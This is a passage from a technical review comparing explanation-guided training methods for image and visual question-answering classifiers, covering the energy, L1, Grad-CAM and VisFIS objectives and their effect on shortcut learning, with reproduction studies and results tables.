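Drawing boxes takes less work than outlining objects, but it is still a lot of work for a large dataset. Rao and colleagues therefore trained the B-cos networks again with boxes for only some of the VOC images. They raised the guidance weight for the energy loss a hundredfold so that the few annotated images still had enough influence.

With boxes for 1% of the images (25 images), EPG rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU rose much less, by at most 1.4 points, while F1 fell by 2.5. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

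They also enlarged the boxes during training by 10%, 25% or 50% and evaluated the networks with the original boxes. The energy loss gave nearly the same EPG and IoU at every size, while the L1 results got steadily worse as the boxes grew.

Suppose, for example, that an image has 100 cells and the correct box covers 4×4 of them, but an annotator draws a looser 6×6 box around it. One map has a score of 1 in each of the 16 correct cells, and a second has a score of 1 in all 36 cells of the loose box.

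| | Map fills the correct box | Map fills the loose box |
|---|---|---|
| Energy loss with the loose box | −1 | −1 |
| L1 loss with the loose box | 0.20 | 0 |
| EPG with the correct box | 1 | 0.44 |
| IoU with the correct box | 1 | 0.44 |

The L1 loss is lower for the second map, so training pushes attribution into the extra cells. The energy loss is the same for both maps, so the task loss determines which one training favors. If the object is already the most useful part of the image for the task, neither loss pushes the network to spread its attribution. However, the energy loss would not penalize attribution to a shortcut next to the object if the enlarged box included it.

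### A partial reproduction

Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these experiments in a paper with the same title followed by *A Reproducibility Study*. Rao and colleagues had trained 480 guided models on VOC and COCO. With limited computing time, Sauter and colleagues trained 18, all on COCO. These covered every combination of three networks, two guidance layers and three losses, with one guidance weight for each combination. They ran each experiment once and call the results indicative rather than conclusive.

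They could not test PPCE, because its loss became "not a number" during training. They don't give a cause, but a single score of zero inside the box makes PPCE infinite. They also did not confirm the claim about L1 and IoU, because the published code included neither the IoU thresholds nor the images used to choose them. Their appendix plots IoU, but they draw no conclusion from it.

Most of the other findings held up:

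- The energy loss again gave the best EPG, and the B-cos network again had the best maps before and after guidance.
- Guidance at the final layer helped with L1 and the energy loss. With RRR\*, EPG either didn't improve or improved only at the expense of F1.
- Both F1 and localization improved together mostly in B-cos networks, whereas Rao and colleagues had seen this in the ordinary network and the X-DNN.
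- The energy loss tolerated enlarged boxes. With L1, boxes enlarged by 25% already produced some networks that were worse than the baseline in both EPG and F1.

RRR\* may have failed because it does not directly reward higher attribution inside the box and can stall when the largest score lies outside it. With only one guidance weight, however, poor tuning explains the failure equally well.

Sauter and colleagues also found that EPG tends to be higher for larger boxes. A map with the same value everywhere has an EPG equal to the box's share of the image, so its EPG is 0.8 when the box covers 80% of the image and 0.05 when it covers 5%. In a guided B-cos network, the correlation between box size and EPG was 0.82. Dividing EPG by the square root of the box area reduced the correlation to 0.17.

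They then trained with this corrected EPG as the loss. F1 was higher than with the ordinary energy loss, but EPG was lower. The correction may simply have weakened the guidance. For a box of 100×100 pixels, the square root of the area is 100, so EPG has a hundredth of its usual weight in the loss. Their published settings list the same guidance weight, λ = 0.5, for both losses. A fair test would increase λ to compensate.

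Their second metric is the share of all positive attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. On 100 COCO test images with a single class, the guided B-cos network averaged 0.16 on this metric, compared with 0.35 for EPG (the share inside the box) and 0.33 for the share of in-box attribution that falls on the object. For any one image, the new metric is the product of the other two.

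A score of 0.33 is low for a loss that is supposed to focus on the object, since it means two thirds of the attribution in the boxes fell on background. Sauter and colleagues don't report how much of each box the object fills, so we can't tell whether this is better than an even spread.

They also tested whether exact outlines are worth the extra work when only a few images need them. On VOC, training with outlines for 8% of the images gave slightly worse results than training with boxes for the same share. They suggest that the background inside a box provides useful context. Like their other results, this one comes from single runs.

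### When the surroundings help

Sauter and colleagues surveyed 110 participants to find out when people need context. The survey used six images, each showing either a real car or a toy car. Participants first saw only the part inside the bounding box and had to decide whether the car was real. They then saw the whole image and could change their answer.

Participants changed their answer 99 times, and 80% of these changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. They named the car itself as the main guide to their decision only 24% of the time. Sauter and colleagues had picked the images because the surroundings seemed necessary, so the survey can't show how common such cases are. But it shows that a mask of the object can exclude the information that decides the label. For example, a toy car and a real one may look the same until something nearby reveals their size.

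The opposite holds for a waterbird on land, where the surroundings are misleading. The annotation mask has to encode which of the two situations applies, and no choice of loss or attribution method can make up for a mask that encodes the wrong one.

### Marking the shortcut or the object

Annotators can mark either what the network should ignore or what it should use. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of feedback on pictures of clothing with a bright 4×4 square in one corner. In one dataset the corner is random, and in the other it is the same for all images of a class. They trained a small convolutional network with a squared Grad-CAM penalty.

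The table gives accuracy and two Dice scores, which measure the map's overlap with the clothing and with the square. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

| Corner | Marked region | Overlap with clothing | Overlap with square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.65% |
| Random | Clothing | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.20% |
| Random | Square | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.53% |
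| Fixed by class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.00% |
| Fixed by class | Clothing | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.50% |
| Fixed by class | Square | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.21% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking the square is more valuable because it led to higher accuracy and much better overlap with the clothing. The overlap result is clear in both datasets, but the accuracy advantage is only 0.3 points in one and 1.7 in the other, and each row of results comes from a single network.

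The overlap with the square is hard to interpret because the square is so small. A map that marks 200 pixels, including all 16 pixels of the square, has a Dice score of only 0.15. Low scores before guidance therefore don't mean that the network ignored the square.

All four guided networks were less accurate than the unguided ones, by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Hagos and colleagues consider this drop small enough to accept for better maps. The test images also contain squares, and if these still predict the label, a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy. If they don't, the guidance made the network worse at recognizing clothing.

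## Whether the model changes or only its map

A lower explanation loss means that one kind of attribution map fits the masks better. To check whether the network itself has changed, researchers apply a different attribution method, test the network on shifted data, or repeat the training with meaningless masks to see whether the gains disappear.

### Training on one map and inspecting another

Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of correcting a network and inspected each result with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. Three of the six were the input-gradient penalty, its Grad-CAM version and CDEP. A fourth penalty multiplies input gradients by influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training image would affect the trained network. Their version of HINT replaces the original ranking loss with the squared distance between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the object. The counterexample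 method adds copies of the training images with random values in place of the shortcut, and uses no explanation loss.

The table shows their results, in percent, on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing. The last three columns give the share of the square's pixels that are active in each kind of map. A pixel is active if its score is above a threshold set by the average score.

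| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Active, input gradients | Active, Grad-CAM | Active, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares | 98.7 | 89.1 | | | |
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.7 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 90.2 | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Influence-function penalty | 96.6 | 87.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
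| CDEP | 89.8 | 76.7 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| HINT | 99.0 | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 99.1 | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

Grad-CAM maps are a poor guide to accuracy here. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty has the lowest Grad-CAM share, but it was 10.8 points less accurate than the network trained with the input-gradient penalty, whose Grad-CAM share is five times as high.

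LIME does much better. None of the methods used LIME maps in training, and on data with squares, ranking the seven kinds of training by LIME share gives almost the same order as ranking them by test accuracy. Only ordinary training and HINT swap places, and their accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points. LIME perturbs the image, so it is closer to a test of behaviour than the other two attribution methods are. The pattern is weaker on Decoy MNIST, where HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6% but the LIME share fell only from 59.8% to 53.8%.

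A network can have low test accuracy even if it no longer uses the square. With the Grad-CAM penalty, training accuracy was only 90.2%, although the square alone is enough to predict every training label. The gap between training and test accuracy was 11.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the network that never saw a square and 41.2 for ordinary training. The Grad-CAM penalty therefore seems to have removed most of the shortcut while making the network worse at recognizing clothing. HINT had a gap of 40.8 points, so it left the shortcut in place. All these test accuracies are somewhat inflated because Friedrich and colleagues chose the guidance weights by accuracy on the shifted test images.

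On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty removed the square from input-gradient maps but not from Grad-CAM or LIME maps. Accuracy returned to the level of training without squares, so some of the remaining highlighting is probably an error in the maps. The network has two 5×5 convolutions. With the usual 2×2 pooling between them, a corner cell of the last convolutional layer responds to a 14×14-pixel area that includes part of the digit. A pen stroke there can therefore make the corner of the Grad-CAM map bright.

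Maps can also miss a shortcut. In one example from Friedrich and colleagues, the ordinary network's Grad-CAM map for a digit leaves the square blank, even though the network's test accuracy shows that it relies on the squares.

In a separate experiment, each loss was added only after 50 passes of ordinary training. Most methods, including the input-gradient penalty, still restored test accuracy, so an explanation loss can change a network that already depends on a shortcut.

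### Better maps without better accuracy

For the skin-lesion photographs (ISIC19), Friedrich and colleagues made two test sets with the same cancerous lesions. The harmless lesions have a coloured patch in one set and no patch in the other. Values in the table are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Training | Patch active in Grad-CAM maps | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches | Difference |
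|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 4.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 27.4 | 94.2 | 88.1 | 6.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 0.9 | 92.3 | 88.4 | 3.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 28.5 | 94.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 |
| CDEP | 5.4 | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| HINT | 22.0 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 5.1 |
| Counterexamples | 36.6 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 5.1 |

None of the methods improved accuracy on images without patches. The Grad-CAM penalty almost removed the patch from the Grad-CAM maps, but the difference in accuracy between the two test sets shrank by only 0.7 points, little more than the variation between runs. Friedrich and colleagues infer from the higher accuracy with patches that the networks still use them to some extent. Harmless lesions with patches might also be easier to classify for other reasons, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the shortcut.

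They still count the cleaner maps as proof that the methods are useful. This assumes the maps are faithful, which they acknowledge is an open question.

### Penalizing several maps at once

If a penalty mainly corrects the map it penalizes, an obvious remedy is to penalize several maps together. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, sum several explanation losses, each with its own guidance weight. The table gives the active share of the square on Decoy MNIST and the test accuracy on both decoy datasets, in percent.

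| Penalized maps | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 78.9 | 58.3 |
| Input gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 | 97.4 | 78.6 |
| Input gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 98.1 | 86.9 |
| Both, plus influence functions | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 98.3 | 88.4 |

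The combinations gave low shares in all the gradient-based maps and slightly lower shares in LIME maps. They did not raise accuracy above that of the input-gradient penalty alone, which had almost no room to improve because it already matched training without squares. The experiment therefore shows that several maps can improve together, but not that this makes a better network. Adding the input-gradient penalty to a Grad-CAM penalty did raise accuracy on clothing by 8.3 points compared with penalizing Grad-CAM alone.

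The input-gradient penalty also reduced the share in integrated-gradient maps to zero, although training did not use those maps. There is no sign here of the problem in the saturation example, where a zero gradient hid a dependence that integrated gradients revealed.

### Training with meaningless masks

If a method works because the masks tell the network what to ignore, it should stop working when the masks contain no useful information. In their comparison of six methods, Friedrich and colleagues tried arbitrary masks, which cover a small rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge that contains no object or square. They also tried empty masks and masks that cover only half of the correct region. The table gives the change in test accuracy compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

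| Dataset and masks | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | CDEP | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +18.2 | +17.7 |
| Digits, half | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Digits, arbitrary | +3.3 | −4.2 | +17.8 | +4.1 |
| Digits, empty | +1.0 | +1.8 | +3.5 | −0.4 |
| Clothing, correct | +31.1 | +20.3 | +18.4 | −0.1 |
| Clothing, half | +24.2 | +12.4 | +16.8 | +21.0 |
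| Clothing, arbitrary | +1.4 | +7.9 | +12.2 | −3.2 |
| Clothing, empty | +1.3 | +0.5 | +6.0 | −2.3 |

The input-gradient penalty passes this test. Its gains with arbitrary masks are smaller than the variation between runs, so nearly all of its benefit depends on the masks marking the square. CDEP fails because on digits it gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones.

Friedrich and colleagues don't explain why CDEP improves regardless of the mask. One possible explanation is that a strong penalty at the edge also weakens a convolutional filter's response in the corners, because the filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image. CDEP ran with a guidance weight of one million.

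HINT's result on clothing is puzzling because masks covering half the garment helped by 21 points, while complete masks didn't help at all. That failure may therefore come from poor settings rather than a general weakness of rewards.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, ran a similar control on networks that answer questions about images. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the typical answers to a type of question differ between training and test. They trained with the original HINT loss and with Wu and Mooney's relaxed version, but replaced the human importance score of each image region with a random number between 0 and 1. The random scores gave similar results to the human ones, even when they drew new random numbers for every pass over the data.

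They conclude that the losses help by regularizing the network, which here means keeping it from fitting the question wording too closely. Without guidance, the network scored 84.0% on the training questions but only 40.1% on the test questions, so anything that loosens its fit to the training answers could help.

The ranking loss formula suggests how random numbers can have this effect. Take two regions with network scores a and b. A random ranking puts them in the wrong order half of the time, and the loss is then |a − b|. With new rankings in every pass, the average loss is half the sum of these differences over all pairs. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, it is (2 + 3 + 1)/2 = 3. This average is lowest when all regions have the same score, and it also falls when all scores shrink, so the loss becomes a general penalty on gradients. Quintin Pope, in *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*, similarly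 guesses that random annotations limit the size of the input gradients and so make the model smoother.

### Four objectives that need real annotations

Ying and colleagues developed VisFIS partly in response to this result. They add four objectives to the task loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the network should answer correctly when it sees only the important objects.
- **Uncertainty:** it should give all answers similar probabilities when it sees only unimportant objects.
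- **Invariance:** the attribution scores of unimportant objects should be zero.
- **Alignment:** the attribution scores should have a high cosine similarity with human importance scores.

Only invariance and alignment are explanation losses. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses directly constrain the model's output when objects are hidden, much as Heo and colleagues did with their perturbations. To hide an object, Ying and colleagues replace all the numbers that describe it with −1.

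The tests of VisFIS used computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI) and two sets of photographs (GQA and VQA-HAT). Questions were grouped by their first few words, and each group was divided unevenly between the training data and a shifted test set. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Hiding random objects | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
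| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets when the annotations were random, so its gains depend on real annotations. The gains were smaller for LXMERT, a larger pretrained network. Its accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

Ying and colleagues then randomized the annotations for one objective at a time. Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions was 43.8% with real annotations. It fell to 36.7% when the annotations for sufficiency were random, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. It rose slightly, to 44.2%, for invariance.

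The annotations mattered most for sufficiency, which doesn't use an attribution map, but they also mattered for the cosine reward. The invariance objective, which is the most like the penalty of Ross and colleagues, either acts as general regularization or contributes nothing in this combination. On Decoy MNIST, by contrast, the input-gradient penalty needed correct masks. The shift in VisFIS is in the wording of the questions, so there may have been no strong visual shortcut for the penalty to remove.

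### Which attribution method to train on

Ying and colleagues also compared attribution methods as training targets, using CLEVR-XAI validation questions without a shift. With alignment as the only added objective, expected gradients scored at most 71.8%. Every other method scored between 70.9% and 71.2%, including input gradients, attention weights and SHAP, which fits a linear model to the outputs for random subsets of objects. Using up to 30 extra passes through the network for each map did not help.

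With all four objectives, the order changed. Accuracy was 72.6% with input gradients, 72.4% with expected gradients and 71.9% with keep-one-in, which hides all objects but one and records the output.

Ying and colleagues found keep-one-in more faithful than input gradients on two measures, but training on it gave lower accuracy. They measured faithfulness on networks trained with randomly hidden objects. When such a network saw only the objects that keep-one-in ranked highest, its confidence fell by 3.3 points, compared with 5.0 for input gradients. Hiding the highest-ranked objects instead reduced confidence by 18.2 points for keep-one-in and 16.0 for input gradients. The differences are small, and the validation questions had no shift, so these results are weak evidence about which method would best remove a shortcut.

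### When a plausible map is informative

The final VisFIS networks had less plausible maps than ordinarily trained networks. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between keep-one-in maps and human importance scores was 0.29 for ordinary training and 0.23 for VisFIS, although VisFIS was 7 points more accurate on shifted questions. Training on alignment alone gave the highest correlation, 0.37, but lower accuracy than VisFIS. Across all the networks, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 ± 0.19.

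Ying and colleagues sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their maps were. Among the most faithful maps, the network was correct about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human scores, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, this agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.

If a map reflects what the network used, its agreement with the human scores means that the network used the right objects; otherwise, the agreement may be a coincidence. Ying and colleagues caution that the link between plausible, faithful maps and correct answers is not necessarily causal, so making faithful maps more plausible may not correct wrong answers.

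They also asked whether measurements on ordinary test data can predict accuracy on shifted data. Across 100 networks trained on CLEVR-XAI, ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86 with shifted accuracy. Adding plausibility and faithfulness left the correlation at 0.86. Adding measures of sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance gave 0.85, while adding the network's average confidence raised it to 0.91. On GQA, adding the map measures raised the correlation slightly, from 0.86 to 0.87. However, the shift was again in the questions, and the maps covered only the images.

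Pope suggests training the network so that its attribution method describes it better, for example by requiring that changes to low-scoring parts of the input have little effect. VisFIS offers limited support for this idea. Its objectives generally did not make maps more faithful, but combining the sufficiency and uncertainty objectives gave a better balance between the two faithfulness measures than any other training Ying and colleagues tried.

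### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between maps and accuracy using shortcuts in the images themselves. They first trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish one cross from two in artificial images. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. The ordinary network had a test AUC of 0, so it followed the box completely. Guided networks did better, and those whose maps matched the crosses more closely had a higher AUC.

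They then built two datasets from real chest X-rays:

- **Hospital shortcut:** the task is to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the healthy patients come from one source of X-rays and 90% of the sick patients from another. The mask is a circle that excludes the edges of the image.
- **View shortcut:** the task is to detect pneumonia. In training, the X-rays of 90% of the sick patients show the chest from one direction, and most healthy patients' X-rays show it from the other. The masks are boxes around the signs of the disease.

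Both relations reverse in the validation and test images. Viviano and colleagues compared the loss of Ross and colleagues with GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask. They also trained networks only on copies of the images in which the pixels outside the mask were shuffled. Activation matching penalizes the distance between the network's internal activations for the full image and for its shuffled copy. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart and trains the first network to prevent this.

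The table gives the test AUC and the IoU between the mask and the strongest part of the integrated-gradient map, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | AUC, hospital | IoU, hospital | AUC, view | IoU, view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
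| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Loss of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the hospital data, activation matching and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC, but training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC while changing IoU much less. On the pneumonia data, activation matching had the best AUC and the worst map. Viviano and colleagues conclude that good maps and good generalization are at most weakly connected in real images, and they doubt that maps can be used to tell whether a network relies on a shortcut.

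GradMask's result on pneumonia was not counted as an improvement because an AUC of 0.49 is chance level. The ordinary network's AUC is 0.20, far below chance, because its predictions follow the X-ray view, which points to the wrong label. GradMask therefore changed the network's behaviour, and the rise to 0.49 suggests that it removed most of this dependence on the view without teaching the network to recognize the disease.

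The view also affects the whole X-ray, including the parts inside the boxes. A network can therefore infer the view from pixels inside the mask, and its map would look perfect. Conversely, Viviano and colleagues point out that filters learned inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it, so a map can highlight the background even if the network learned nothing from it.

The poor results for Ross and colleagues' loss are weak evidence against it. Viviano and colleagues searched for guidance weights between 0.0001 and 10, and on both X-ray datasets with a shortcut the search selected 0.0001, the smallest value allowed, so the penalty was probably almost inactive. On the hospital data, the search also selected a learning rate about twelve times smaller than for ordinary training, which may explain why the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.57.

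With the hospital shortcut removed from the data, GradMask still raised the IoU from 0.42 to 0.48, while the AUC went from 0.93 to 0.94. The map improved, but the predictions hardly changed because they needed little correction.

All these results relied on validation images with the reversed shortcut. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same shortcut in training and validation, and set every guidance weight to 1. On the hospital data, GradMask kept its advantage, with a test AUC of 0.74 against 0.64 for ordinary training. On pneumonia, GradMask and ordinary training both had an AUC of 0.37, and activation matching fell to 0.33. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validation data from a different source than the training data. A hospital wouldn't need to know the exact cause of the shift, so this may be practical if it can obtain X-rays from elsewhere.

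### Penalizing every useful feature

Pope proposes a test that would rank attribution methods by how hard they are to fool. It reverses the usual aim of explanation-guided training:

1. Take a dataset with masks that mark every feature a network could use for the task.
2. Train a network with a penalty on the attribution scores of all these features.
3. Increase the guidance weight until the scores are close to zero.
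4. Measure the accuracy.

The network can now classify well only if it uses features that its attribution map doesn't show. If accuracy stays high, the attribution method missed what the network was doing, but if accuracy collapses, the method was hard to evade. Pope proposes this but reports no results. Piland and colleagues did something similar when they trained networks whose class activation maps pointed to the edges of the image, without harming performance.

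Two small models from earlier sections show what the test could reveal. In the linear model with two inputs, a strong gradient penalty on both inputs drives both weights to zero, so accuracy falls to chance. The cubic model had perfect training accuracy despite a gradient of zero at both training points, so a flexible network can depend on an input even where its input gradient is zero.

A penalty on integrated gradients is harder to evade. The scores for an image x add up to F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the penalty covers every pixel and all scores are zero, the output for every image equals the output for the baseline. If F is the difference between the logits of two classes, the network then gives every image the same answer.

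This protection depends on F being the difference between the two logits. If F is only the true class's logit, the network can carry all the evidence in the other logit, which is the same loophole as with Grad-CAM.

The protection also fails if some pixels remain unmarked, even if they contain no information about the class. Let the output be min(x₁, x₂), where the unmarked pixel x₁ is always 1 and the marked pixel x₂ is 3 for one class and 0 for the other. The output is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, so it separates them perfectly. With a zero baseline, x₂ gets a score of 0 in both cases, so the penalty has no effect.

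A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret than high accuracy. A strong penalty can disrupt training even if it isn't hard to evade, as the low training accuracy of the Grad-CAM penalty on Decoy Fashion-MNIST suggests. An attribution method with noisy gradients might appear robust only because networks can't learn much under its penalty. Pope's test would also put more pressure on the network to evade the penalty than ordinary guidance does, because in ordinary guidance the network can lower both losses by switching to a permitted feature. A method that fails the test could therefore still be good enough when the permitted features are easy to learn.

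## Which choices carry over to shifted test sets

A direct way to compare attribution methods and losses is to train a model with each on data that contains a known shortcut, then measure accuracy on images where the shortcut fails. Few studies do this with the same training images for every model.

### Waterbirds-100 with 48 boxes

Rao and colleagues tested the energy and L1 losses on Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a bird on its usual background. They used the same three networks as on VOC, each with its own attribution method, and guided each one at the input or at the final layer. About 48 of the training images (1%) had a box around the bird. Each guided result is the average of four runs (two random seeds and two random choices of annotated images), and each unguided result is the average of two.

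The paper's main results cover the B-cos network with guidance at the input. The table adds results from the supplement for the other networks and layers. It shows accuracy in percent on the two groups that never appear in training.

| Network and attribution method | Guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, input times gradient | None | 53.7 | 39.6 | 46.7 |
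| | Input, L1 | 51.1 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| | Input, energy | 47.9 | 42.4 | 45.2 |
| | Final layer, L1 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| | Final layer, energy | 60.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| X-DNN, integrated gradients | None | 38.6 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| | Input, L1 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| | Input, energy | 49.2 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| | Final layer, L1 | 42.8 | 45.1 | 44.0 |
| | Final layer, energy | 54.2 | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| B-cos contributions | None | 43.4 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
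| | Input, L1 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 44.1 |
| | Input, energy | 56.1 | 40.4 | 48.3 |
| | Final layer, L1 | 49.4 | 34.3 | 41.9 |
| | Final layer, energy | 53.1 | 41.0 | 47.1 |

With only two classes, every wrong answer on these images is the one the background suggests, so the mean is the rate at which the network follows the bird when bird and background disagree. Only the ordinary network with guidance at the final layer exceeds 50%. In all other cases, the network still follows the background more often than the bird, even where guidance helped.

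On Waterbirds-100, the ordinary ResNet-50 gained the most, about 12 points with the energy loss at the final layer, even though B-cos networks had the best-localized input maps on VOC. The ResNet-50's map at the final layer is nearly the same as a Grad-CAM map. The ordinary network also started from a higher mean than the other two, so the ranking reflects the networks as well as the attribution methods.

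The guidance layer made a large difference only for the ordinary network. Guidance at its input raised accuracy on landbirds on water, lowered it on waterbirds on land, and barely changed the mean. The energy loss gave similar means at both layers for the X-DNN and the B-cos network.

The energy loss did better than L1 in five of the six comparisons of means. Some of these differences are uncertain, since the standard deviation for a single group reaches 10.4 points. Both losses also had a guidance weight of 0.05, although they don't lower the score of a cell outside the box equally strongly. For such a cell, the slope of the energy loss is EPG divided by the sum of the positive scores, while the slope of L1 is 1 divided by the product of the number of cells and the highest score. If the positive scores average 5% of the highest score over the whole map, and EPG is 0.5, the slope of the energy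 loss is ten times that of L1. L1 might have done better with a larger weight.

### Guiding the same network towards the background

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to classify the background as land or water with masks that marked everything outside the box. In the training images, bird and background always agree, so the labels are the same in both tasks and only the masks differ. This makes the reversed task a good control. If the masks affect which feature the network uses, it should classify by the bird more often after training with bird masks than with background masks.

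We can calculate both rates from the published group accuracies. The table gives the percentage of conflicting images on which the network's prediction matches the bird, again as the mean of the two groups.

| Network and guidance layer | Energy, bird masks | Energy, background masks | L1, bird masks | L1, background masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, input | 45.2 | 48.5 | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary, final layer | 58.4 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 46.1 |
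| X-DNN, input | 48.1 | 34.3 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| X-DNN, final layer | 48.4 | 36.2 | 44.0 | 38.7 |
| B-cos, input | 48.3 | 33.5 | 44.1 | 36.8 |
| B-cos, final layer | 47.1 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 37.0 |

In five of the six rows, the choice of mask moved the network in the intended direction, by 12 to 16 points with the energy loss and 2 to 10 points with L1. The exception is the ordinary network with guidance at the input, which followed the bird slightly less often with bird masks than with background masks under both losses. The penalty therefore did not train this network to use the intended region. This fits Rao and colleagues' suspicion that the input maps of ordinary networks are too noisy to optimize well, at least with so few boxes.

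Sauter and colleagues repeated the experiment for the B-cos network with guidance at the input. They had to write their own code, ran each version once, and trained the guided networks for 60 passes instead of 350. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 40.5% to 52.1% with L1 and to 55.0% with the energy loss, which is close to the original result. They give no figure for landbirds on water, but overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.4% with the energy loss. If the two familiar groups scored as they did in the original study, accuracy on landbirds on water must have risen from roughly 30% to 44%, a much larger gain than the 3 points in the original.

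In the reversed task, the energy loss helped again, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 59.5% to 63.1%. L1 lowered it to 57.2%.

Petryk and colleagues had guided networks on the same dataset with masks that CLIP generated from text, so nobody had to draw boxes. Rao and colleagues write that a small number of boxes can be similarly effective, but their Waterbirds results include no network trained with CLIP's masks. Comparing numbers across the two papers would be unreliable because even the unguided networks differ, with the lowest group scoring 34.3% in one paper and between 37.2% and 39.6% in the other.

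### Three kinds of shortcut

Waterbirds-100 has one kind of shortcut at one strength. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel varied both in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted grey pictures of clothing onto small colour photographs, at a random size, angle and position, and trained networks to recognize ten types of clothing. Each dataset has one of three shortcuts:

- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper-left corner.
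- **Background:** the category of the photograph behind the garment.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matches the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the shifted test set it matches in 10%, the rate expected by chance. The mask is the exact outline of the garment.

They tested the four VisFIS objectives separately. Invariance and alignment are the two explanation losses, here applied to input gradients. Alignment is again a cosine loss, while invariance normalizes the map and then adds up the absolute scores outside the mask. If the normalization makes all scores add up to 1, the invariance loss is the energy loss plus 1, applied to absolute gradients. Sufficiency and uncertainty add training images that show only the garment or hide it, and don't use a map.

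Sufficiency produced the largest average gain in accuracy on the shifted test set, 4.8 percentage points, while uncertainty rarely helped. The explanation losses raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, although they increased the share of attribution inside the mask by up to 14 points.

The results behind these averages varied with the shortcut. No objective made much difference when the training data had no shortcut or a weak one. Sufficiency helped most when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly predictive background. Many of the gains came with equal or lower accuracy on test images where the shortcut still worked, as one would expect if the networks relied on it less.

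Ying and colleagues got their best results by combining all four objectives. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined them, some of the patch results improved, but the combination often lost the advantage of the best single objective and reduced accuracy more where the shortcut still worked. They reused the guidance weights from the separate experiments, so a joint search might have found a better combination.

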